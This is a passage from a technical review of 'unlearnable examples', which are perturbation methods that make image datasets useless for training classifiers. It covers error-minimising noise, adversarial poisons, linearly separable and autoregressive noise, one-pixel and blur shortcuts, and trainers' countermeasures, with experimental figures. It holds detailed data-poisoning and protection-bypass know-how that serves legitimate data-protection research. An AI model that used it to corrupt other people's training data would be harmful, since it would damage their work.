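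Protectors can make a class pattern harder to find, but doing so can weaken the protection. Huang and colleagues tried a patch of noise covering a quarter of the picture, at a random position each time, and accuracy was 19.19%. With two patterns per class, chosen at random for each picture, it was 25.41%. Both were more sensitive to Fast AutoAugment, which raised accuracy to 36.69% and 56.20%. A patch covering a sixteenth of the picture gave almost no protection. These tests predate the method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, so they do not show whether random positions or multiple patterns would withstand it.

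Sample-wise noise is harder to remove but not hard to detect. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, train a very simple network on a suspect dataset and flag the dataset if the network classifies more than 70% of the training images correctly. Clean photographs are too varied for such a network to reach that accuracy, but it can easily learn both sample-wise and class-wise noise. Anyone who protects data with either form should assume that a trainer who checks for it will find it.

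### Random noise and early stopping

Class-wise noise can protect pictures even when its pattern is random. Huang and colleagues drew a random number between −ε and ε for every brightness value. The network learned almost as usual when each picture had its own noise, but it eventually failed on clean pictures when all the pictures of a class shared the same noise.

A pattern shared by all cat pictures gives the model a shortcut, because the pattern is always present, whereas ears and whiskers vary and are sometimes out of view. But a random pattern of faint dots takes the model some time to learn, and until then it learns from the content of the pictures. Clean test accuracy therefore rises at first and then collapses, after about the 15th epoch in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

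The trainer can exploit this by early stopping: saving the model after each epoch and keeping the copy that does best on held-out images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) recorded both the highest and the final clean test accuracy over 100 epochs. With class-wise random noise, the model peaked at 66.58% and ended at 11.64%. Reporting only the final figure would make this protection look nearly perfect.

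Error-minimising noise left a much lower peak, 33.77% for the sample-wise form and 33.22% for the class-wise form. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also counted the epochs until the training loss fell below 0.5, and found that the perturbations that models learned fastest had the lowest peaks. The practical advantage of computing the noise with a surrogate that has barely begun to train is therefore that a new model can use the noise almost at once, before it has learned much else.

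Some researchers describe early stopping as a passive defence against the noise, since even trainers unaware of the protection would apply it. It works only if the held-out pictures are clean. If a trainer sets aside part of the scraped data for validation, that part also contains protected pictures, and the model's accuracy on them keeps rising as it learns the noise. In the 2023 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a model trained on pictures with sample-wise error-minimising noise correctly classified 99.99% of the protected validation pictures and 10.02% of the clean ones. To find the best moment to stop, the trainer needs a small set of labelled pictures known to be clean.

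### Does the model ignore the pictures or learn the noise?

Huang and colleagues say that with class-wise noise, the model learns the link between the noise and the label. They see no such explicit link with sample-wise noise, since every picture has its own noise, and argue that the model instead ignores pictures on which its error is already low. The second explanation is the "nothing to learn" idea that motivated the method.

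The 99.99% result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model had never seen the validation pictures or their individual noise, yet it classified nearly all of them correctly, and it did no better than chance when the noise was removed. The perturbations of different cat pictures must therefore share something that the model learned and used. The loop can produce this similarity without anyone intending it, because a single surrogate determines the direction in which every picture of a class changes. Yu and colleagues tested the noise without the pictures and found that even a linear classifier could sort all of it into the right classes.

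Zhu and colleagues also shifted every brightness value by half the full range, which ruins most of the original content but leaves the noise pattern in place. Accuracy on protected pictures stayed at about 98% or higher.

In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues added the class-wise noise of a wrong class to clean test pictures and counted how often the model chose that class. Once at least 80% of its training pictures had been protected, the model did so about 75% of the time. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports a similar test for four other protection methods. Models classified 86% to 100% of unseen pictures correctly when the perturbation of the right class was added, but at most 6.4% when it came from another class.

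The model therefore learns from protected data, but it learns mostly the noise. An owner who wants the data to be worthless will also care how much the model learns about the pictures. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, followed a ResNet-18 through training on protected CIFAR-10. During the first three epochs, its accuracy rose on both the training pictures and the clean test pictures. After that, training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell.

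Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how much of this early learning remains. They took networks from every stage of training on protected data, froze all the layers but the last, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. If the earlier layers had learned to pick out ears or wheels, the new layer could use that. The highest accuracy was 39.56% for sample-wise noise and 34.09% for class-wise noise. An untrained network with random weights reached 35.97% in the same test, so the frozen layers had learned almost nothing useful. With class-wise random noise, the highest accuracy was 66.79%, which fits its high peak under early stopping.

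Ye and colleagues found that a model's weights change more slowly, and by less, when it trains on protected data than on clean data. This seems to support the "nothing to learn" explanation, but we would also expect it if the model learned the noise quickly. Once the model has learned the noise, its loss is close to zero on every protected picture and its gradients are tiny. The low loss then keeps it from learning the content, so the original explanation describes later training fairly well but leaves out the beginning, when the model has to learn the noise.

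Dang and colleagues used this order of events to design a countermeasure. They found that it matters most to keep the first layers of a network from learning the noise, because those layers pass what they learn on to the rest. Their method detects the tight grouping of pictures by class that appears when a model has begun to rely on the noise, then returns to the previous epoch's weights and slows down learning, beginning with the first layers. For ResNet-18 on sample-wise noise, this raised accuracy from 19.93% to 58.63%. Adding random colour changes, conversion of some pictures to grey and a final round of training raised it to 87.05%. The model reached this accuracy using only pictures with the noise, so their content could still be learned.

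### Changing the objective

Later methods change what the protector minimises or how the protector minimises it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a version that treats protection as a game in which the protector moves first and the trainer responds, and that trains a separate network to generate the noise with less computation. Another replaces measured accuracy with a certified upper limit on the accuracy a trainer can achieve.

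Zhu and colleagues' MI-UE, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps the alternating loop but optimises the noise to reduce the mutual information (MI) between a network's features for a clean picture and those for its protected copy. Features are the signals in the layer just before the class scores. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if the two are independent. If the protected features reveal little about the clean ones, a model trained on protected pictures should do badly on clean ones.

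Mutual information is difficult to estimate for long lists of numbers, and more difficult to minimise. Zhu and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how the features are distributed, that it falls when the features of protected pictures within a class vary less. The protector can therefore make all protected cats look alike to the surrogate. For each picture in a batch, the main part of the new loss is

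ln(1 + A / B),

where B adds up how similar the picture's features are to those of its own class, and A does the same for the other classes. Both sums use an exponential, so that close similarities count far more than weak ones. If A and B are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if B is a hundred times larger than A, it is 0.01. A smaller second term reduces the distances between features. The surrogate itself still trains on the ordinary loss.

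With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8 levels, MI-UE cut accuracy to 9.95%, compared with 24.17% for error-minimising noise. At 4 levels, MI-UE still cut accuracy to 10.49%. It also outperformed error-minimising noise on a vision transformer (15.51% against 27.35%) and a two-layer network (17.82% against 32.50%). On CIFAR-100 and the 100 ImageNet classes, error-minimising noise already brought accuracy close to chance in these experiments, so MI-UE had little room to improve on it. Computing MI-UE for CIFAR-10 took 3.6 hours, about one and a half times as long as error-minimising noise, but half the epochs gave nearly the same protection.

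Zhu and colleagues also propose that such protection works by reducing mutual information. Across the methods they compared, larger falls in mutual information generally went with larger falls in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). The relationship is loose, though, as two methods with almost the same mutual information, 0.609 and 0.613, left accuracies of 11% and 23%. Their stronger evidence is that adding a penalty on mutual information to error-minimising noise, with nothing else changed, lowered accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%.

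MI-UE's advantage over error-minimising noise is much smaller when the trainer cleans the images first. Strong JPEG compression restored accuracy to 81.35% for MI-UE and 82.78% for error-minimising noise. The most effective countermeasure against each method restored accuracy to 86.18% and 91.42% respectively.

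## Adversarial perturbations as data protection

Error-minimising noise protects a picture by making it too easy to classify. An older approach optimises directly for the protector's real aim, a high loss on clean pictures. This requires estimating how the perturbations will change the trainer's final weights. Three methods from 2019 and 2021 do this in different ways, but all three protected CIFAR-10 less well than a simpler method that skips the estimate.

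### Three approximations of the two-level problem

DeepConfuse, from Feng, Cai and Zhou's *Learning to Confuse* (2019), uses a second network, the generator, to turn each picture into a perturbation. The generator's last layer can only produce values between −ε and ε. The method runs 500 trials, each with a new surrogate that starts from random weights:

1. Train the surrogate on pictures with the generator's current noise, and record its weights at every step.
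2. Return to each recorded set of weights and calculate where one more training step on noisy pictures would take them.
3. Adjust the generator so that the surrogate's loss on clean pictures is higher after that step.

DeepConfuse approximates a full training run with single steps taken from many points along it, so it misses any harm that builds up over many steps. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8 levels, it cut the accuracy of a small five-layer network from 77.28% to 28.77%. Training 500 surrogates is slow, and producing the noise for CIFAR-10 takes five to seven days by a later estimate. But the finished generator can perturb a new picture in one pass without knowing its label, which would suit a platform that handles uploads as they arrive.

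Gradient alignment tries to turn the trainer's own steps in the wrong direction. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, first train a surrogate on clean pictures. They then calculate how its weights would have to move to get those pictures wrong, using the reversed loss −ln(1 − p), where p is again the probability of the correct class. This loss is 4.61 when p is 0.99 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, so lowering it teaches the model to reject the right answer. Finally, they adjust the perturbations to minimise

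1 − cos(a, b),

where a is the gradient of the reversed loss on the clean pictures and b is the ordinary training gradient on the perturbed ones. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. In that case, a trainer who takes an ordinary step on the protected pictures also takes a step towards misclassifying clean ones.

The alignment holds only at the weights of the trained surrogate for which the protector computed it, whereas the trainer's model starts from random weights and passes through many others. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it runs eight restarts of 240 steps and each step requires the derivative of a gradient. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 93.16% to 36.83%. When Fowl and colleagues trained the same architecture with an independent, widely used training script, accuracy was 55.34%, about 18.5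 points higher, even though only the training recipe had changed.

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced training with a formula. In theory, a network with infinitely wide layers learns in a predictable way. Its average predictions at any moment depend only on the labels and on how similar the pictures are to one another, as measured by a function called the neural tangent kernel:

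predictions = K′ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y.

- K holds the similarity of every protected picture to every other.
- K′ holds the similarity of each held-out clean picture to each protected one.
- Y holds the labels of the protected pictures.
- η is the step size and t is the length of training.
- I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.

With a single protected picture whose similarity to itself is 1, the formula simplifies to k × (1 − e^(−ηt)) × y. The prediction for a held-out picture starts at zero and moves towards the label y in proportion to its similarity k to the protected picture. The protector can therefore calculate how each brightness value affects the loss on clean pictures without tracing a training run. Real networks, though, have layers of finite width, and their measure of similarity changes as they learn.

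The matrix K needs a row and a column for every picture, so Yuan and Wu split the dataset into blocks and solve each one separately. With blocks of 4,000 pictures, processing CIFAR-10 takes about five hours. Smaller blocks are faster but protect much less. ResNet-18's accuracy was 39.68% with blocks of 4,000, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000, 80.34% with blocks of 100 and 89.78% with blocks of one. The protection depends on computing perturbations for many pictures together, which suggests that an artist with a hundred works would gain little from this method.

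The protector also has to guess how long the trainer will train, a value denoted t. With a small t, the best setting, Yuan and Wu reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.29%, compared with 41.10% for DeepConfuse. With t set to infinity, accuracy was 81.45%, because trainers stop long before such perturbations take effect. The perturbations form simple, coarse patterns when t is small and become finer and harder to see as t increases.

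In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) conclude that error-minimising noise and several shortcut-based methods protect data better than neural tangent attacks do. They also rank DeepConfuse above neural tangent attacks, whereas Yuan and Wu had found the reverse, so their relative ranking probably depends on the training setup.

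### Attacking a surrogate that stays fixed

Three months after gradient alignment, the same group published something much simpler. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean pictures, freeze it, and compute an ordinary adversarial example from every picture they want to protect. They then publish the altered pictures with their original labels. If θ* stands for the frozen weights, the untargeted version is

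maximise L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

which pushes each picture away from its own class, towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. The class-targeted version is

minimise L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ)), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where g is a fixed rule that assigns each class a different one, such as cat for dog. Because θ* does not depend on the perturbations, the protector can treat every picture separately. Both versions use projected gradient descent, as error-minimising noise does, with 250 steps. Fowl and colleagues also vary the pictures at random while computing the noise, so that it survives a trainer's augmentation.

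Suppose the surrogate gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". The loss towards the target class, "cat", is −ln(0.02) = 3.9. Each step shifts every brightness value slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. When the probability of "cat" reaches 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and the surrogate classifies the picture as a cat. The picture still looks like a dog to a person and is still labelled "dog".

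The protector does this to every dog picture in the dataset. The trainer's network then learns to associate the faint cat features in thousands of these pictures with the label "dog". Ordinary cat pictures also contain cat features, so the network later labels them "dog" too. The protected pictures still show real dogs, and a network could in principle learn from those as well, but the results suggest that it mostly doesn't.

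ResNet-18 reached 94.56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean images. Accuracy fell to 40.14% when each pixel in the training images could be changed by up to 4 intensity levels, and to 6.25% when the limit was 8. The last figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the model must have learned something that makes it favour wrong answers.

The choice of objective matters most when there are many classes. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a budget of 8 levels reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63% with the untargeted version and to 1.45% with the class-targeted one, still above the chance level of 0.1%. ImageNet contains many closely related classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog. An untargeted perturbation can meet its objective by making the surrogate classify one terrier as another breed of terrier, and that breed may differ from one photograph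 to the next. The features paired with a given label in the trainer's data are then inconsistent, and many of them are nearly right. A fixed target gives every picture of a class the features of the same wrong class, which may be as unrelated as a lorry or a mushroom.

### Right features, wrong label

Fowl and colleagues argue that adversarial examples contain useful features of the class they imitate, and that the protection comes from pairing those features with the wrong label. Two observations support this. The trainer's network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on the protected pictures, so the protection does not work by stalling training, which is TensorClog's approach. The same network fails on the clean originals, although it was trained repeatedly on perturbed versions of them.

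The most direct evidence that the perturbations carry useful information comes from changing the labels. Fowl and colleagues replaced each protected picture's label with the frozen surrogate's output and trained a new network. It reached 75.69% accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with 6.25% when the original labels were used. The network learned to recognise real cats from pictures of dogs labelled "cat", which it could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

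Extra information in the surrogate's labels cannot explain the recovery. The new labels in this experiment were full lists of probabilities, which can pass on some of what the surrogate learned from clean data. But accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.98%, when the label was only the most probable class.

The second result implies that the consistency that makes class targeting so effective also makes it easier to reverse. If the surrogate classifies every perturbed dog as a cat, and likewise for the other classes, relabelling only renames the network's outputs. A trainer could train on the published labels and rename the outputs afterwards, using a few dozen clean pictures to work out which names to swap.

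### Why Huang and colleagues found the opposite

Huang and colleagues had tested the same idea a few months earlier and rejected it. In their experiments, sample-wise error-maximising noise, their name for adversarial perturbations, did not stop a network from learning CIFAR-10. They attributed this to the known robustness of deep networks to small perturbations in training data. Class-wise error-maximising noise worked better, but accuracy still peaked at about 50% before it fell.

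Both groups used a ResNet-18 trained on clean data as the surrogate and a budget of 8 levels. Huang and colleagues took 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Fowl and colleagues took 250, used a fixed target class, and randomly varied the pictures during the computation. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

In a 2022 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined the effect of the number of steps by using Fowl and colleagues' code to compute targeted perturbations with 10, 100 and 250 steps, then training a ResNet-18 on each set for 100 epochs. They also measured how often the perturbed images fooled four other networks trained on clean data. The table also includes a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and an attack that also changes colours and bends shapes.

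| Attack | Other networks fooled | Highest clean test accuracy | Final clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| 100 steps | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| 10 steps with momentum | 33.63% | 71.18% | 25.27% |
| 100 steps, with colour and shape changes | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 lowered the final accuracy by 50 points with everything else held constant. Too few steps can therefore make the method look nearly useless, even with a target class. This also fits the wrong-label explanation, since networks other than the surrogate rarely classified perturbations from 10 steps as another class.

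The number of steps is not the whole explanation. Momentum reduced accuracy to 25.27% with only 10 steps, and the attack with colour and shape changes fooled nearly all the other networks yet gave almost no protection. That attack differs from the rest in several ways, so its failure is hard to interpret, but it shows that stronger adversarial examples do not always protect data better. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also did not test 20 steps, and Fowl and colleagues' comparison began at 50. The evidence shows that the number of steps can produce a gap of this size, but not how much the target class and the random variation contributed to this particular disagreement.

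The table also shows that with 250 steps, the trainer's model reached 57.30% accuracy at the eighth epoch, seven times its final accuracy, so early stopping would give the trainer a mediocre classifier instead of a useless one. In the same experiments, error-minimising noise left the model with a higher final accuracy but a peak of only about 34%. Which method protects better depends on whether the trainer has clean pictures to test with.

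### Self-ensemble protection

A frozen surrogate represents only the end of training, but the perturbations have to influence a network from its first steps. In *Self-Ensemble Protection*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) therefore look for perturbed pictures that a network would misclassify throughout training. They train one ResNet-18 on clean pictures for 120 epochs and save a copy, or checkpoint, every eight epochs. Each perturbation has to work against all 15 checkpoints.

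Attackers often combine several networks to make adversarial examples transfer better, but training many networks on a large dataset takes a lot of compute. Checkpoints from a single training run can provide much of the same variety. Chen and colleagues found that different checkpoints' gradients for the same image are nearly orthogonal, as are those of networks with different architectures.

They also changed what the perturbation aims for. Networks trained for a long time tend to gather the features of each class closely around an average. Instead of raising the probability of the target class, Chen and colleagues minimise

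‖h₁(x + δ) − c₁‖² + … + ‖h₁₅(x + δ) − c₁₅‖²,

where hₖ gives the last-layer features of a picture at checkpoint k, and cₖ is the average of those features over all clean pictures of the target class. A protected dog then has nearly the same features as an average cat at every stage of training. A further refinement tries out 15 small updates with randomly chosen checkpoints before each real one, which keeps the result from fitting a few checkpoints too closely.

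The gain is clearest with a budget of only 2 levels, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 42 dB. Chen and colleagues gave each method about the same amount of computation, except for the ordinary ensemble, and measured the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Networks trained by the protector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' method | 1 | 41.35% |
| Checkpoints only | 1 | 19.92% |
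| Checkpoints and average features | 1 | 16.91% |
| Full self-ensemble protection | 1 | 14.68% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 30 | 16.32% |

Most of the improvement comes from the checkpoints. The 41.35% is surprising because Fowl and colleagues reported almost the same accuracy, 40.14%, with twice the budget. The two groups' training setups must differ in a way that affects the results, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between the two.

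At a budget of 8 levels, self-ensemble protection reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 2.65% on CIFAR-100. Fowl and colleagues' method had reduced it to 6.25% and 3.49%, so there was little left to gain at that budget. Chen and colleagues also report 0.00% on ImageNet, against 12.20% for error-minimising noise, but this comparison is unfair because they protected ten clearly different classes out of 100 and measured accuracy on those ten alone. The 12.20% figure matches the one that Huang and colleagues published for a dataset in which all 100 classes were protected.

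Perturbations with small budgets transfer better to some networks than to others. With a budget of 2 levels on CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 20% for ResNet-18 but 66.73% for VGG16, an older design that reaches roughly 75% on clean data. A protector who tested only on ResNet-18 would miss the failure on VGG16.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with partly protected datasets complicate the explanation that networks learn to match features with the wrong labels. In one experiment, they left five classes of CIFAR-10 clean and gave the other five the features of the clean ones, so that dogs, for example, had airplane features. The trained network recognised the five clean classes well and assigned every clean picture of the protected classes to one of them. If it had simply learned that airplane features mean "dog", it should have had trouble with real airplanes. In another experiment, only the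 airplanes were clean and all nine other classes had airplane features. The network then classified every clean test picture as an airplane.

The network could evidently tell added airplane features from a real airplane. In the second test, it seems to have learned to classify any picture without a perturbation as an airplane. The relabelling experiment shows that adversarial perturbations contain features of the target class, but they also have recognisable features of their own, which a network can use as a shortcut. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review is consistent with this, since it describes the images from neural tangent attacks and several similar methods as linearly separable.

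### Early tests against countermeasures

Researchers first tried general-purpose countermeasures against these methods, and most had little effect. When Fowl and colleagues tested gradient alignment, a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10 reached 44.82% accuracy without any countermeasure. Adding random noise as large as the perturbations raised this to 48.36%. Differentially private training, which limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to it, gave 44.18%. Blurring the pictures lowered accuracy to 24.26%, presumably because a blur with a two-pixel radius also removes much of the content of a picture only 32 pixels wide. None of these countermeasures was designed to counter gradient alignment, so the tests give little evidence of how well a trainer who knows the method could overcome it.

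Adversarial training was far more effective, restoring ResNet-18's accuracy from 4.73% to 82.51% on images with Chen and colleagues' strongest protection. Chen and colleagues also combined their perturbations with a change of any size to one pixel. This held accuracy at 13.19% when the adversarial training used the usual L-infinity limit, but accuracy reached 71.01% with an L2 limit. A trainer could therefore overcome the combined protection just by trying both limits.

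Chen and colleagues argue that protection remains practical despite adversarial training, which multiplies the computation needed for training and yields a less accurate model than training on clean data. That may deter someone who needs the best possible classifier, but a trainer who can accept 82% accuracy instead of 95%, and can pay for several times the computation, gets a working model from the protected pictures. In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong found the same weakness in neural tangent attacks, along with a vulnerability to simple image transformations that the 2021 tests had not revealed.

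## Shortcut patterns made by design, and how the three families compare

Error-minimising noise makes a surrogate model more confident in the right class, while adversarial perturbations push it towards a wrong one. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of pixel values, could sort most or all of both kinds of noise into the right classes without the pictures. Its accuracy was 100% on error-minimising noise, class-targeted adversarial examples, DeepConfuse and neural tangent attacks, and 91.5% on untargeted adversarial examples. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a linear classifier reached only 49.9%.

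Data are linearly separable if a linear classifier can sort them without error. None of these methods aims to make its noise linearly separable, so Yu and colleagues checked whether the separability came from the surrogate networks, whose usual building blocks make them behave linearly over small regions. They rebuilt two of the methods with smoothly curved building blocks, and the noise was still almost perfectly separable. They concluded that all these methods work by giving the trainer's network a shortcut.

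### Why a model prefers a shortcut

Researchers already knew of shortcuts that arise by accident. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes them in computer vision, language processing and other fields. Some language models, for instance, scored well on a test of reasoning by relying on single words such as "not".

A deliberately added pattern can displace real features in training because it predicts the labels better. Suppose a trainer wants to tell 500 cats from 500 dogs, and ear shape gives the right answer for 90% of them. A model that uses only ear shape does best by giving a probability of 0.9 to the class that ear shape suggests, which makes its average loss 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33. Now the protector adds one faint pattern to every cat picture and another to every dog picture. A model that uses only the patterns is always right on the training pictures,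 so its loss can fall almost to zero. Ear shape adds nothing to the patterns in 900 pictures and suggests the wrong class in the other 100, so training shifts weight from ear shape to the patterns.

Ordinary test pictures have no pattern. A model that relies only on the patterns gives the same answer for all of them and gets 50% right, although it could have got 90% right by using the ears. But if the model has learned to use the ears even slightly, its answer depends on them whenever the pattern is missing, and accuracy returns to 90%. The pattern therefore protects the pictures only if the model learns almost nothing from the natural feature.

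### Noise from 25 random numbers

If an easy pattern is all that matters, a protector should be able to make one without a surrogate and without looking at the pictures. Yu and colleagues tested this with synthetic noise, which later papers call LSP, for linearly separable perturbations. For pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and a block size of 8, it works as follows:

1. For each class, choose a different corner of a 25-dimensional cube at random. A corner is a list of 25 numbers, each of which takes one of two values.
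2. For each picture, draw 25 random numbers scattered around the corner of its class.
3. Enlarge each number into a block of 8 × 8 equal values and arrange the blocks in a 5 × 5 grid, which measures 40 × 40.
4. Crop the grid to 32 × 32, scale it so that the root-mean-square change is 6 levels, and add it to the picture.

LSP gives each cat image its own mosaic of coarse squares, but all the cat mosaics resemble one another. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images protected this way reached 13.54% test accuracy. Generating the noise took less than three seconds without a graphics processor, while error-minimising noise and adversarial examples each took about an hour with one. For 100 ImageNet classes, LSP still took less than three seconds, while the other two took about eight hours or more. LSP also worked when Yu and colleagues protected only some of the people in a face dataset.

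The protection was weaker with more classes. Accuracy was 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on the 100 ImageNet classes, where chance is 1% for both. This is slightly better protection than sample-wise error-minimising noise gave in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but much worse than their class-wise noise gave. An older network, VGG-11, still reached 28.3% on CIFAR-10.

The protection depends on the blocks. When Yu and colleagues instead drew a separate number for every brightness value, the noise was just as easy to separate, but the network learned to classify clean pictures almost as well as it would have without protection. The difference comes from augmentation, because a shift of one pixel replaces every value of fine noise with an unrelated one, whereas most of an 8 × 8 block still overlaps its old position.

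### Autoregressive noise

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, designed a pattern to suit the way convolutional networks process pictures. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. In the pattern, called autoregressive noise, each value is itself a weighted sum of the values before it.

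For example, in a row of numbers where each value is the average of the previous two, the starting values 4 and 2 lead to 3, 2.5, 2.75 and so on. A filter with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives exactly zero at every position in this row, because it subtracts each value from the average of the two before it. The filter gives other results on a row made by a different rule, so a network that has learned it can recognise the rule whatever the starting values were.

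For pictures, the window is 3 × 3, and eight values determine the ninth. Each class has its own eight weights for each colour channel. The protector fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, slides the window across the rest to generate the remaining values, discards the random part, and scales the noise to an L2 norm of 1. Because the starting numbers differ, no two pictures get the same noise. The eight weights add up to 1, so the matching filter also gives zero on flat areas of the picture, such as a clear sky, which makes the noise there easy for the network to identify.

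On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced accuracy to 11.75% for a ResNet-18 and 19.66% for a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on sliding filters in the same way. Noise made with the same ten sets of weights also reduced accuracy to 6.77% on street-view digits and 11.65% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. Rescaling the noise doesn't change which filter cancels it, which may be why it remains effective when very faint. At half the norm, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 14.28%, compared with 48.07% for error-minimising noise of the same size.

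### One pixel per class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, reduced the pattern to a single pixel. For each class, the protector considers all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 picture and the eight extreme colours in which red, green and blue are each either off or at full strength. This gives 8,192 candidates. The protector picks the one with the highest ratio of

average change ÷ variance of the change,

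taken over all pictures of the class, and then sets that pixel to that colour in every one of them. A pixel that is nearly always dark in ship pictures, for example, might turn white. The search takes about 30 seconds.

ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 15.56% on CIFAR-10 and to 9.68% on 100 ImageNet classes. The pictures' content was practically intact, since a network trained on clean data still classified 99.52% of the altered training pictures correctly. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on the altered pictures reached 90% training accuracy with its weights much closer to their random starting values than those of a network trained on clean pictures. Weights that recognise real ships still exist, but the network learns to use the pixel first, which leaves little training error to drive further learning.

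Data augmentation can also easily disrupt a single-pixel shortcut. Cutout, which sometimes blanks out the pixel, raised accuracy to 61.68%. RandAugment, which applies random distortions and colour changes, raised it to 71.18%, and the two together raised it to 79.70%. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the pixel with error-minimising noise, which held accuracy to 33.85% when both augmentations were used. Altering three or four pixels per picture also helped, but left more visible dots.

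### A different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) uses a secret number, the key, to generate one random blur filter per class. In a 3 × 3 filter, one randomly chosen weight is 1 and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. After applying the filter, the protector divides the picture by its largest pixel value to return it to the normal range. The trainer's network learns to recognise the blur.

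Processing CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.66% to 18.48%. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 80.66% to 8.96%. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the protector deletes the originals, since anyone with both versions of a picture could work out the filter.

CUDA's changes to images are more visible than those of other methods. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* measured them as at least 3.8 times as large, in L2 norm, as those of six other methods. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) put the average change at about 22 levels and the PSNR at 18.8 dB. When Liu and colleagues limited the blur's changes to the usual 8 levels, a ResNet-18 reached 87.45% accuracy, so almost all the protection was gone. CUDA's results therefore shouldn't be compared with those of methods that stay within 8 levels as though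 the images were equally usable.

Li, Wang and colleagues also noticed, in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, that blurred pictures tend to have dark outermost pixels, presumably because the filter extends past the border, where there is no image. A simple classifier using only the four edges identified the blurred pictures with more than 85% accuracy. Their countermeasure moves every pixel by a random distance of up to two pixels in each direction and blends the neighbouring values. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 26.49% to 71.90% on CIFAR-10, but only from 25.74% to 37.80% on 100 ImageNet classes. Later blur methods are designed to resist such restoration.

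### A surrogate with no hidden layers

LSP ignores what is in the pictures. Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, does use the pictures but replaces the deep surrogate with a linear classifier f. The protector trains f on the clean pictures for 30 rounds and freezes it. For each picture x with label y, the protector then looks for a δ within 8 levels that minimises

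0.9 × L(f(δ), y) + 0.1 × KL(f(x − δ), uniform),

and publishes x − δ. The first term is low when f can tell the class from δ alone. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the published picture are from an equal share for every class, and is zero when f has no preference.

The linear classifier associates δ with the picture's own class, so subtracting δ makes the picture look less like that class to the classifier. In effect, PIL computes adversarial examples against a very simple surrogate and keeps the original labels, as Fowl and colleagues did with a deep surrogate. It therefore belongs to the adversarial family as much as to the shortcut-based one.

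PIL took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10 and left ResNet-18 with 12.77% accuracy, compared with 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on 100 ImageNet classes. The last two figures are much closer to chance than LSP's. Some other networks were more accurate, with ResNet-50 reaching 20.32% on CIFAR-10 and MobileNet-V2 reaching 28.48% on street-view digits. Results also varied between runs. The same settings gave 15.98% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in another of the paper's experiments.

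Liu and colleagues also tested the two terms separately. With only the second, which hides the content from f, accuracy was 90.71%, so there was practically no protection. With only the first, accuracy was 13.12%. The easy pattern therefore provides nearly all the protection, and hiding content from a linear model makes that protection somewhat steadier when the trainer uses other augmentations.

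Liu and colleagues also make a broader claim, that unlearnable examples of all kinds make deep networks behave more like linear models. They tested this indirectly by moving every brightness value of a test picture by one level in the direction that raises the model's loss. A single step like this is fully effective against a linear model because the direction doesn't change along the way. A network trained on a half-protected dataset lost 44.4 points of accuracy, compared with 28.0 for one trained only on clean pictures. Seven other methods also made networks more fragile, by 10 to 25 points.

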